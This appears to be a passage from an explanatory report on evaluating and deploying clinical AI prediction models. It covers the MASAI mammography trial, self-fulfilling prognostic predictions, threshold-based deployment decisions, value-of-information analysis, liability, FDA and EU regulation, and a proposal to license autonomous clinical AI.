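Advice leads to action more directly in breast screening. A woman with a suspicious mammogram comes back for more tests, which usually show whether she has cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. The AI system marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score. The score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it.

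*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

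| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Even the increase in detection took a large trial to establish. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that the increase was not quite statistically significant in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

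The interval cancer rate is closer to a health outcome, because these cancers tend to be more aggressive and screening gave the women who have them no warning. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The upper limit of 18% narrowly met the trial's aim, which was to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial, but the statistics don't establish that it would be true of other women.

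Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen from 93 to about 17. Chance may explain part of the gap. For most of the other additional cancers, AI presumably either found them earlier than the next screening would have, or found cancers that would never have made the woman ill. The second case is called overdiagnosis, and it harms the woman because she may have unnecessary surgery.

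Accuracy figures cannot show whether the extra cancers found with AI are dangerous or overdiagnosed. Gommers and colleagues report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, counting interval cancers as missed. With AI, screening detected 338 cancers and there were 82 interval cancers, so the sensitivity is 338/(338 + 82). Detecting an overdiagnosed cancer raises sensitivity as much as detecting a dangerous one.

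The *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, treats the additional cancers as a sign of real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused trouble could have the same features. Hernström and colleagues provide better evidence in their figures for cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, where overdiagnosis is a particular worry. Screening with AI found 23 more of these cancers, about half of them high-grade, but did not find more of the lowest grade. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), though these differences may be due to chance.

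The results so far concern cancers, and a reduction in deaths would take much longer to show. Hospitals can reasonably adopt the system without waiting for that evidence, because if women do about as well with AI and radiologists do 44% fewer readings, radiologists can spend the time they save on other patients. This matters a good deal where radiologists are scarce.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

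Accurate advice can harm patients, although in Kenya and Sweden most people expected that at worst it would make no difference. The harm can also make the model look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. Because the treatment has unpleasant side effects, the centre decides to give it only to those likely to live longest. It builds a model that uses tumour growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it better than slow-growing ones do.

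Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. When everyone has radiotherapy, 60 of the patients with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast tumours survive six months. Radiotherapy has no effect on the slow tumours, but without it only 20 of the patients with fast tumours survive. The model predicts that patients with slow tumours will survive and that patients with fast tumours will die.

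| | Everyone treated | Only patients with slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Accuracy of the model | 60% | 70% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Following the model causes 20 additional deaths within six months. Each of those deaths makes a wrong prediction right, so accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, and the AUC rises too. A hospital that monitored only these measures would conclude that the model had improved.

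Clinics do withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis. van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant partly to avoid aggressive treatment that seems futile. The danger is greatest when the treatment keeps people alive. If doctors had withdrawn life support from every patient classed as high risk by the neurological intensive care model described earlier, most of those patients would have died and the model would have looked very accurate.

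A hospital could also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model because its measured accuracy fell, when it fell because the model was helping patients. Suppose a model sorts 200 people into 100 at high risk of a heart attack, of whom 30 will have one without treatment, and 100 at low risk, of whom ten will. Doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves the risk. The drug prevents 15 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups now have more similar heart attack rates. If the hospital withdrew the model for poor performance, future patients would lose that benefit.

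Checking calibration would reveal a problem in the cancer example, because the model gave patients with fast tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survived after the change. But the usual response to poor calibration is to update the model, which would be harmful here. The new version would put these patients' chances at 20%, which would seem an even better reason not to treat them.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed the outcome it predicts. Their proof covers a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact and doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody. For each group of patients,

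change in survival rate = change in share treated × effect of treatment on survival

If the same prediction fits a group before and after, the left-hand side is zero. So either the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment made no difference to survival.

They go too far in concluding that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, because a model can be useful without changing the outcome it predicts if it spares patients some other harm. If the centre had instead stopped giving radiotherapy to the patients with slow tumours, everyone's chance of survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, but 100 people would have avoided the side effects.

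This problem mainly affects forecasts of events that treatment can change. Flagging a cancer that is already present doesn't change whether the patient has it. But a diagnostic model can seem more accurate than it is if only flagged patients get a definitive test, because many of the cases it missed are never found. MASAI avoided much of this bias by following women for two years after a normal result.

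van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a randomised trial like the one at Penda. They also recommend models that predict what would happen to a patient under each treatment. For the cancer centre, such a model would put the chance of survival at 60% with or without radiotherapy for slow tumours, and at 40% with it and 20% without it for fast ones. The centre would then have known whom to treat. But its own records could not have supplied the figures for survival without radiotherapy, because it had treated everyone.

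## How to decide on deployment

A hospital seldom has a randomised trial of the model it is considering, run on patients like its own. It has to decide on weaker evidence, and it can guard against wishful thinking by taking its decisions in a fixed order:

1. Name the action that a prediction will trigger.
2. Measure how well current practice does with local patients.
3. Fix the acceptable trade between missed cases and false alarms.
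4. Set a separate ceiling for grave errors.
5. Look at the model's results and choose.

The first step is to specify the action the model will inform, because the threshold depends on it. A model good enough to prompt closer monitoring may be disastrous as a reason to stop treatment. A regulator can likewise approve a product for some actions and not others.

Current practice is hard to measure. *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) reports the bioethicist's view that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients. Even a paired-error audit works only if somebody finds out what happened to the patients clinicians did not flag. In the running example, current practice leaves 850 patients unflagged, of whom 40 are ill. Suppose the clinic gives a definitive test to a random 200 of the 850 and finds nine who are ill. Its best estimate is 38 missed cases per 1,000 patients, but the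 true number could be from about 20 to 70. That range is much wider than the difference of ten missed cases between the model and current practice, so the clinic would need to test far more people.

Managers should decide how to weigh missed cases against false alarms before they see the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose the weighting that favors the model. A manager who wants the model, and has seen it beat current practice at a threshold of 25% but not at 10%, can easily find a respectable argument for 25%.

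The ceiling is needed because, in a net benefit calculation, enough small gains can offset any number of disastrous errors. Suppose ten of the 100 ill patients have a form of the condition that kills within a day, and that current practice misses two of them and the model misses four. At a 25% threshold the model still has the higher net benefit, because the formula counts those four as ordinary missed cases. The clinic could in principle give them more weight instead of setting a ceiling, but people find it hard to agree on such a weight. A rule that the model may not miss more of these patients than clinicians do now is easier to state and check. A ceiling of zero would be a mistake, since current practice would fail it too.

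If a model makes no grave error in n patients, the true rate of grave errors could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes roughly 3,000 patients without a grave error. Few hospitals can test a model on that many patients before deployment, so most will have to pool records with other hospitals or keep counting errors after deployment.

The choice is easy if the model beats current practice at every reasonable threshold and stays under the ceiling, but often it will not clearly do either.

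### Whether there is a minimum accuracy

In *How accurate do you want it?*, Sternini, Ravizza and Cabitza (2020) propose sorting diagnostic models into classes by the harm a wrong or late diagnosis could do, and expecting higher accuracy where the harm is worse. Their examples, from least to most serious, are psoriasis, osteoarthritis of the knee, breast cancer and outbreaks of influenza.

Sternini and colleagues reviewed 59 papers to see what accuracy researchers already accept. In those papers, models described in mildly favourable words, such as "good" or "satisfactory", had an average accuracy of 82%. They turn this into a rule of thumb they call the die-roll threshold. Under this rule, a decent model should be wrong no more often than a die lands on any one chosen face, about 17% of the time, so its accuracy should be at least 83%. They point out that estimates of doctors' own diagnostic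 error are similar, at 13% to 15%.

The rule gives poor answers for several cases that have come up already:

| | Accuracy | Passes 83%? | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging nobody in the running example | 90% | Yes | Find no one who is ill |
| The model in the running example | 90.5% | Yes | Beat current practice only at thresholds above about 18% |
| The PERC checklist for lung clots | about 30% | No | Beat doctors' judgement at thresholds below about 4% |
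| The slightly better model for chest pain | 47% | No | Find more emergencies than the nurse, with fewer needless referrals |

The nurse is right about only 39% of the patients with chest pain, so a regulator who applied the rule would reject a model that is better than the nurse. The 83% figure also comes from how pleased researchers were with their results, which has little to do with what happens to patients.

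Sternini and colleagues call their rule crude and warn that even their risk classes are too coarse, because each contains very different diseases. In the papers they reviewed, accuracy did not rise with the seriousness of the disease (it averaged 86% for psoriasis and 76% for breast cancer), but sensitivity did, from 75% for psoriasis to 93% for influenza. They suggest that developers were already trying harder to avoid missed cases where these do more harm.

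In a 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues shift the emphasis to decision thresholds, which they argue reflect values and differ between clinical settings. They ask researchers to report net benefit and accuracy at the thresholds clinicians would use, for a range of plausible base rates. This takes more work than checking one number, but it gives results a hospital could use.

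The accuracy a model needs also depends on who uses it. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, simulates nurses who follow a model's advice more often when they are inexperienced or the task is complex. In the simulation,

error rate = share of advice followed × (1 − model's accuracy)

For a novice with a complex task, the model has to be 89% accurate to keep errors below 10%, and 78% accurate to keep them below 20%. By the same formula, a nurse with ten years' experience and a simple task would need a model that is about 80% accurate to keep errors below 10%. Tajima rightly calls these figures illustrative, since the data on how often people follow advice came from laypeople predicting the outcomes of speed dates. The formula also assumes that a nurse who ignores the model is always right, although Tajima tests a version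 without that assumption. A fixed limit on errors also doesn't account for how often novices would be wrong without the model.

### What further evidence is worth

A hospital that is unsure about a model can pay for more evidence, and decision theory offers a way to work out how much that evidence is worth. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of gaining five net true positives per 1,000 patients compared with current practice, and a 40% chance of losing five. The average results per 1,000 patients are

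deploy now: 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1

learn the truth first: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3

The second line is higher because a hospital that learned the model was worse would not use it. The difference, two net true positives per 1,000 patients, is the expected value of perfect information. A hospital with 50,000 such patients a year would gain, on average, 100 net true positives a year from knowing for certain whether the model was worse.

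But if the study delays deployment by a year, the hospital forgoes the 50 net true positives it would have gained, on average, by deploying at once. After that year it gains 150 a year instead of 50. Either policy will have gained 75 after 18 months, so the delay is worthwhile if the hospital expects to use the model for more than six months after the study ends. A language model that its maker may replace within a year might no longer be available by then.

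Real studies also give wrong answers. If a study is right 80% of the time, whichever way the truth lies, the hospital gains

0.6 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 5 = 2

per 1,000 patients, so the study is worth half as much as certainty. A study that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing. After a bad result from such a study, the model would still have an even chance of being better, and the hospital would have no reason to change its mind. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* puts the general point simply: information has value only if it changes the decision.

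Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, evaluate a model that predicts who will die within 30 days of a heart attack. Doctors would give stronger clot-dissolving treatment to anyone with a predicted risk above 2%. In a sample of 500 patients, the model's net benefit was two per 1,000 higher than that of treating everyone. To test whether chance could explain this difference, they drew 10,000 new samples at random from the 500 patients and recalculated both net benefits each time. The model's net benefit was higher in 76% of the samples. In the other 24%, a hospital would do worse by using the model than by treating everyone. The average loss in net benefit over all 10,000 samples was 0.5 per 1,000 patients, counting the loss as zero in samples where the model did better.

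A hospital that treats 500 heart attacks a year would therefore gain about one extra true positive every four years from certainty, which hardly justifies a study. The United States has more than 800,000 heart attacks a year, so certainty is worth about 400 true positives a year nationally, or 19,600 fewer unnecessary treatments. National bodies have good reason to pay for such evidence, because no single hospital will find it worthwhile.

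*Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2025) estimates the value of a study of a particular size. In its version of the heart attack example, a study of 1,000 patients would be worth about 806 true positives a year across the country. This is more than the 400 above because the later calculation starts with more uncertainty about which option is better. Increasing the study size beyond 4,000 patients added little value.

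They also argue that uncertainty should determine whether to do more research, but not whether to adopt the model. If the costs are similar, a hospital should use whatever has the highest expected net benefit today. This advice is sound when the hospital can keep learning after it adopts the model, but less sound when it has signed a five-year contract or can no longer compare the model with unaided clinicians. Adoption may prevent that comparison because clinicians who have seen the predictions may no longer judge patients independently of them. The calculations also cover only the uncertainty from having a small sample, so a hospital whose patients differ from those in the sample has more to learn than the formula suggests.

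### Choices between yes and no

The least disruptive way to start is to run the model silently, without showing its predictions to clinicians, as the Boston-area hospitals did with the sepsis model. The hospital can then count alarms, check whether the predicted risks are well calibrated locally, and see which patients the model gets wrong, but it cannot see how clinicians would respond. It should also decide beforehand what reviewers will do if they notice that the model has flagged a dangerous illness in a patient who is still on the ward. Withholding that warning from the patient's doctor is hard to defend, even though sharing it slightly compromises the comparison between the model and current practice.

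A hospital can also use the model for only some patients. At a 10% threshold, the clinic in the running example should not replace its clinicians with the model. But if nobody assesses the people on its waiting list, current practice has a net benefit of zero for them. The model could then be well worth using for those people, if it works as well for them as it does for the clinic's other patients.

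Another possibility is to give the model to a random share of wards or clinicians. For the hospital with 50,000 patients a year, the results in the first year would be as follows, in net true positives:

| | If the model is better | If the model is worse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model | +250 | −250 | +50 |
| A random half get it | +125 | −125 | +25 |
| Silent running | 0 | 0 | 0 |

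If comparing the two halves shows which method is better, the hospital gains an average of 150 in the second year, for a two-year total of 175. The total would be 100 if the hospital used the model for everyone and learned nothing, and 150 if it ran the model silently for the first year and learned which method was better.

Manski (2018), in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, offers a reason to divide patients even without the benefit of learning. He suggests that decision-makers who cannot defend any particular probabilities should look at regret, meaning the gap between what they achieve and what they could have achieved had they known the truth. In the table, giving everyone the model risks a regret of 250 if it is worse, and giving it to nobody risks 250 if it is better. Giving it to half limits the regret to 125 either way. In general, the share of patients who should get the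 model is

largest possible gain / (largest possible gain + largest possible loss)

If the possible gain and the possible loss are both five, the share of patients assigned to the model is one half. If the possible loss is 15 instead, the share falls to a quarter. Manski would recalculate the share as evidence comes in, which he calls adaptive diversification.

This rule does not depend on how likely the gain is. A hospital that trusted the 60% figure and cared only about the first year's average would use the model for everyone. Manski does not claim that his rule is the only reasonable one. The rule suits a hospital whose 60% is little more than a guess. The case for learning from a random division holds even if the hospital rejects the rest of his argument.

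Writers of medical guidelines usually want similar patients to receive the same care, but dividing patients at random deliberately treats them differently. Manski replies that uniform care makes sense when somebody knows which care is best, but otherwise it may mean making the same mistake with every patient.

He also thinks many trials are larger than necessary for choosing a treatment. The usual sample-size calculations are designed to avoid declaring a difference that isn't there, and give little weight to how much harm a wrong choice would do. If two methods are nearly equal, picking the slightly worse one does little harm. On this view, Penda's clinics could reasonably keep AI Consult because the trial's main estimate favoured it, even though the difference was not statistically significant. The argument doesn't extend to rare disasters, which may not occur in a small trial.

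Whichever option it chooses, the hospital should write down in advance what would make it stop using the model. If the ceiling is one grave error per 1,000 patients, a model exactly at the ceiling would make five such errors on average in 5,000 patients. A rule to stop at ten would halt that model by bad luck about 3% of the time, and would catch a model with three times the permitted rate about 93% of the time. A hospital that checks every week needs stronger evidence before stopping, because each check is another chance to stop an acceptable model by chance. A fall in accuracy alone is a poor reason to stop, because when staff act on a prediction and prevent the event, the prediction looks wrong. The count should restart with each new version of the software.

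### Who answers for a wrong prediction

Emanuel told Southwick that liability, regulation and payment are all unsettled for AI that works without supervision. The medical profession's position is clearer when a clinician makes the final decision. Southwick reports that under a framework published by the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026, physicians remain responsible for weighing the evidence and making decisions.

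Holding a physician responsible for acting on a wrong prediction is reasonable if the physician has the time and information to check it. It is much less reasonable if the physician signs off hundreds of predictions a day. The hospital should be responsible for its choice of model and cut-off, and the manufacturer for faults in the model, which usually only the manufacturer can correct.

A wrong prediction does not by itself show that anyone was careless. In the running example, 45 patients per 1,000 suffer an error that current practice would have avoided, and some of them will be able to prove it. But negligence generally depends on whether the hospital took reasonable care. A hospital has a good defense if it measured how well its existing practice performed, decided in advance what trade-off between errors it would accept, and monitored for serious errors, but not if it relied on the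 vendor's brochure.

The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* describes a model state law that would cap damages for harms such as pain and suffering when a company follows the rules of a supervised testing scheme. The law is meant to bring more companies into the market. But the cap would shift part of the cost of errors from the company to the injured patients, which is hard to justify unless some other fund compensates them.

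### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and makers of the riskiest devices have to supply clinical evidence. Most AI devices are in the middle class, and their makers bring them to market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale in intended use, technology and test performance. Because this clearance is based on a comparison with another product, a hospital cannot infer from it that a model is better than the hospital's own doctors, or that patients do better when the model is used.

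Some decision-support software is exempt from device regulation. It must meet four criteria, one of which is that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation, so they don't have to rely primarily on it. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains that under guidance from January 2026, software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours would still need FDA review. The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians who can check the advice will catch its mistakes, but experiments on automation bias give this little support. Hospitals should test exempt software at least as carefully as software the FDA has cleared.

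The FDA also lets makers change a device without a new application if they described the changes in an approved plan. This helps them fix faults quickly, but a hospital's audit of the old version may not apply to the new one. The hospital's contract with the maker should therefore require notice of every change.

The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices also sorts products by risk. Sternini and colleagues quote its requirement that "Devices shall achieve the performance intended by their manufacturer". The regulation also requires a clinical evaluation, and any remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to patients. Because the manufacturer states the intended performance, a model sold as finding half of all cases could meet the performance requirement in a hospital whose doctors find 60%, so the hospital itself has to compare the model with its doctors.

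Generative AI fits these systems badly because it can produce an unlimited variety of answers. As of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses it. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a new approach. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* explains that the agency would set stricter requirements for a device the more independently it acts and the more its output matters to the patient. Devices would take benchmark tests and then be checked in clinical use, a process the FDA modelled loosely on doctors' training. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper is not yet even draft guidance. The FDA has received more than 500 comments, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

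### Licensing AI like a doctor

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* in *JAMA* in April 2026. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether AI alone will provide the best care, but they agree on how to license AI that makes decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) had already raised the idea of licensing.

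Bergman explained the proposal to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does, while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would receive a one- or two-year licence for a defined set of tasks in that setting. For example, it might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician.

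A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would issue the licences, and states could not override its decisions on competence. The clinic would still be responsible for testing the AI on its own patients, monitoring it and handing difficult cases to people. States are already acting on their own, and Utah allows AI to prescribe some drugs.

The supervised period and the narrow scope are the strongest parts of the plan because they test the AI on the task and the patients it will have. The exams add less, because scores on tests of medical knowledge only moderately predict how often a language model gives dangerous advice, and nearly all the leading models would probably pass.

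An AI system also differs from a doctor in how many patients it can see. After a thousand supervised cases without a grave error, the licensing office could conclude only that the error rate is probably below three in 1,000. A doctor with that record might see a few thousand patients a year, but an AI system licensed in many clinics could see a million. At three grave errors per 1,000 patients, it would make 3,000 before its first annual renewal. The office would therefore need to limit how quickly clinics could adopt a newly licensed system, and raise the limit as the system's record grew.

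In Bergman's rural clinic, though, patients now wait weeks or drive for hours to see anyone, and some come to harm while they wait. The office would have to count those patients too when deciding how many supervised cases to require.
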